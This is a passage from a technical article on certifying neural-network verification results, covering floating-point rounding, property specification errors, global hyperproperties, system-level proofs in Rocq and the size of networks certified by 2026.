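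The simplest remedy is for the developer to calculate how far rounding can move the output, allowing for any order of addition, and verify a property that is stricter by that amount, such as x5 ≤ −0.00001. The slope proof now fails, so the verifier has to split, and its new proof establishes the original property for the deployed program. However, worst-case error estimates grow with depth because each layer multiplies the errors it receives by its weights. In a deep network, the estimate can exceed whatever margin the property has.

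A second approach is to verify the program itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues in general for verifying actual programs instead of idealised descriptions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies tools for checking ordinary software to a network's code, including its floating-point operations. The resulting guarantee is closer to the code that runs, but it loses the most useful property of the proofs in earlier sections. A Farkas vector works because one can add inequalities in any order and cancel matching terms, but floating-point addition permits neither step without an allowance for error.

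Tsao and Talbot propose directed rounding, in which the verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up so that the true value always lies between them. For 0.1 + 0.2, the upper bound becomes 0.30000000000000004, so the verifier correctly fails to prove y ≤ 0.3. The interval is also guaranteed to contain the deployed program's normally rounded result, but only if that program performs the same operations in the same order. The technique has limits on GPUs, which is a serious drawback because the fastest verifiers run on them.

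The input language, VNNLIB, has been part of the problem. Its first version had no way to state which type of number a query was about and no formal definition of what a query meant, so two tools could answer different questions about the same file. Ann Roy, Allen Antony and colleagues presented *VNN-LIB 2.0* at CAV in 2026 to give the language rigorous foundations. Stating the number type would at least make the assumption about it visible, but the proof formats would then need rules for that type.

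### Whether the property is the right one

A checker cannot determine whether the input region and the output condition express what the user wanted. Suppose a network expects distances in kilometres and the user enters the limits in metres. The query then covers inputs a thousand times too large. The property may well hold for those inputs, and the certificate would then be valid, but for the wrong query. Confusing two output neurons or reversing an inequality can have the same effect.

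Some of these mistakes can be detected. If the input condition contradicts itself, an unsat core will show it, and so will a separate query that checks only whether any input is allowed. A user can also submit a property known to be false and check that the verdict is "sat". But an input region in the wrong units passes the check for contradictions, and may also pass the check with a false property.

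A robustness property requires the network to give one label to every image close to a reference image, and this requirement can itself be wrong. If the label is wrong, the certificate guarantees that the network repeats the error on all of those images. The property also requires a wrong answer if the allowed change is large enough to turn a 3 into something people read as an 8.

These properties also don't cover inputs far from the reference images. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that such local conditions cover the input space only sparsely. They instead state conditions on pairs of inputs. Monotonicity, for example, means that raising a certain input never lowers the output, whatever the values of the other inputs. They express such conditions with small auxiliary networks so that a verifier for ordinary queries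 can handle them.

The certificates carry over as long as all the parts use only ReLUs and linear functions, because two copies of a network side by side form a single larger network. However, the query has twice as many neurons, and the number of total patterns is squared. Global conditions are also easy to get wrong. The naive version of global robustness requires any two nearby inputs to have the same class. No classifier that outputs more than one class can satisfy this on a connected input space, because two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary violate it.

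Often the property that matters is about the whole system. For example, whether two aircraft stay apart depends on the network, the aircraft's dynamics and the delay before the pilot reacts. The tool Vehicle lets users state the property required of the network once and use it in a proof about the whole system. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), the file that Vehicle generates for Rocq declares the network as an unknown function, without its weights, and adds the verified property as an axiom.

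The system-level theorem is then true of any function with that property. If the verifier was wrong, the theorem remains valid but does not apply to the real network, and Rocq will not detect the mistake. The Rocq file also does not establish that the network on board is the one the verifier checked. Desmartin and colleagues plan to replace the axiom with a checked proof by extending their soundness theorem, first to complete network queries and then to Vehicle's specifications. This would remove the verifier from the trusted base of the whole system. People would still have to write the system-level condition, but "the aircraft stay 150 metres apart" is easier to review than a list of bounds on five scaled inputs.

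### What had been certified by 2026

The strongest evidence exists only for the smallest networks.

| Evidence for an unsat verdict | Example networks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| full proof, verified checker | vehicle collision avoidance | 137 |
| full proof, unverified checker | ACAS Xu | 300 |
| search tree, with leaves solved again in floating point | convolutional image classifiers | up to 3,920 |
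| verdict only | largest network in NeuralSAT's 2023 tests | 62,464 |

The last network is more than 450 times as large as the first. Neuron counts are a crude measure, because a large network with a small input region can be easier to verify than a small one with a large region, but they reflect the general picture. Full proofs exist for controllers, small text classifiers and small image classifiers, and PICID's rate of over 99% accepted proofs comes from benchmarks of this sort. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* puts the limit for uncertified verifiers at a few million neurons. Large language models are far too large for either kind of tool.

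Nearly all the certified networks use ReLU. Desmartin and colleagues expect other functions made of linear pieces, such as max pooling, to be fairly simple to add. Verifiers rely on approximations for smooth functions such as tanh, and Marabou produces no proofs for these. Complete methods also face a theoretical obstacle, because deciding queries with such functions exactly is tied to an old open problem about formulas with exponentials. However, a certificate for a single unsat verdict needs less than a full decision method, because it can use straight lines that provably stay on one side of the curve. For example, tanh(b) ≤ b for b ≥ 0, because the slope of tanh is never more than 1. Given a library of such facts, each proved once, a Farkas vector would complete the certificate.

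Proof-producing tools also lag behind verifiers in the architectures they handle. The verification competition has included vision transformers and image generators, and papers at CAV 2026 present new methods for transformers and for networks that label every pixel of an image. None of the proof-producing tools described here has certified networks of these kinds. A transformer multiplies values that both depend on the input. Such products are not linear, so proofs about transformers would need further rules for bounding them.

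Fast verifiers may close the gap by producing certificates themselves. *ny*, a verifier written in Rust, returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown", and its developers say that for eligible proofs it also writes a certificate in exact fractions for an outside checker. Limiting certificates to eligible proofs is a sensible compromise as long as users can tell which verdicts have them, because a tool can then use every method it has to reach a verdict and attach a certificate when those it used allow it.
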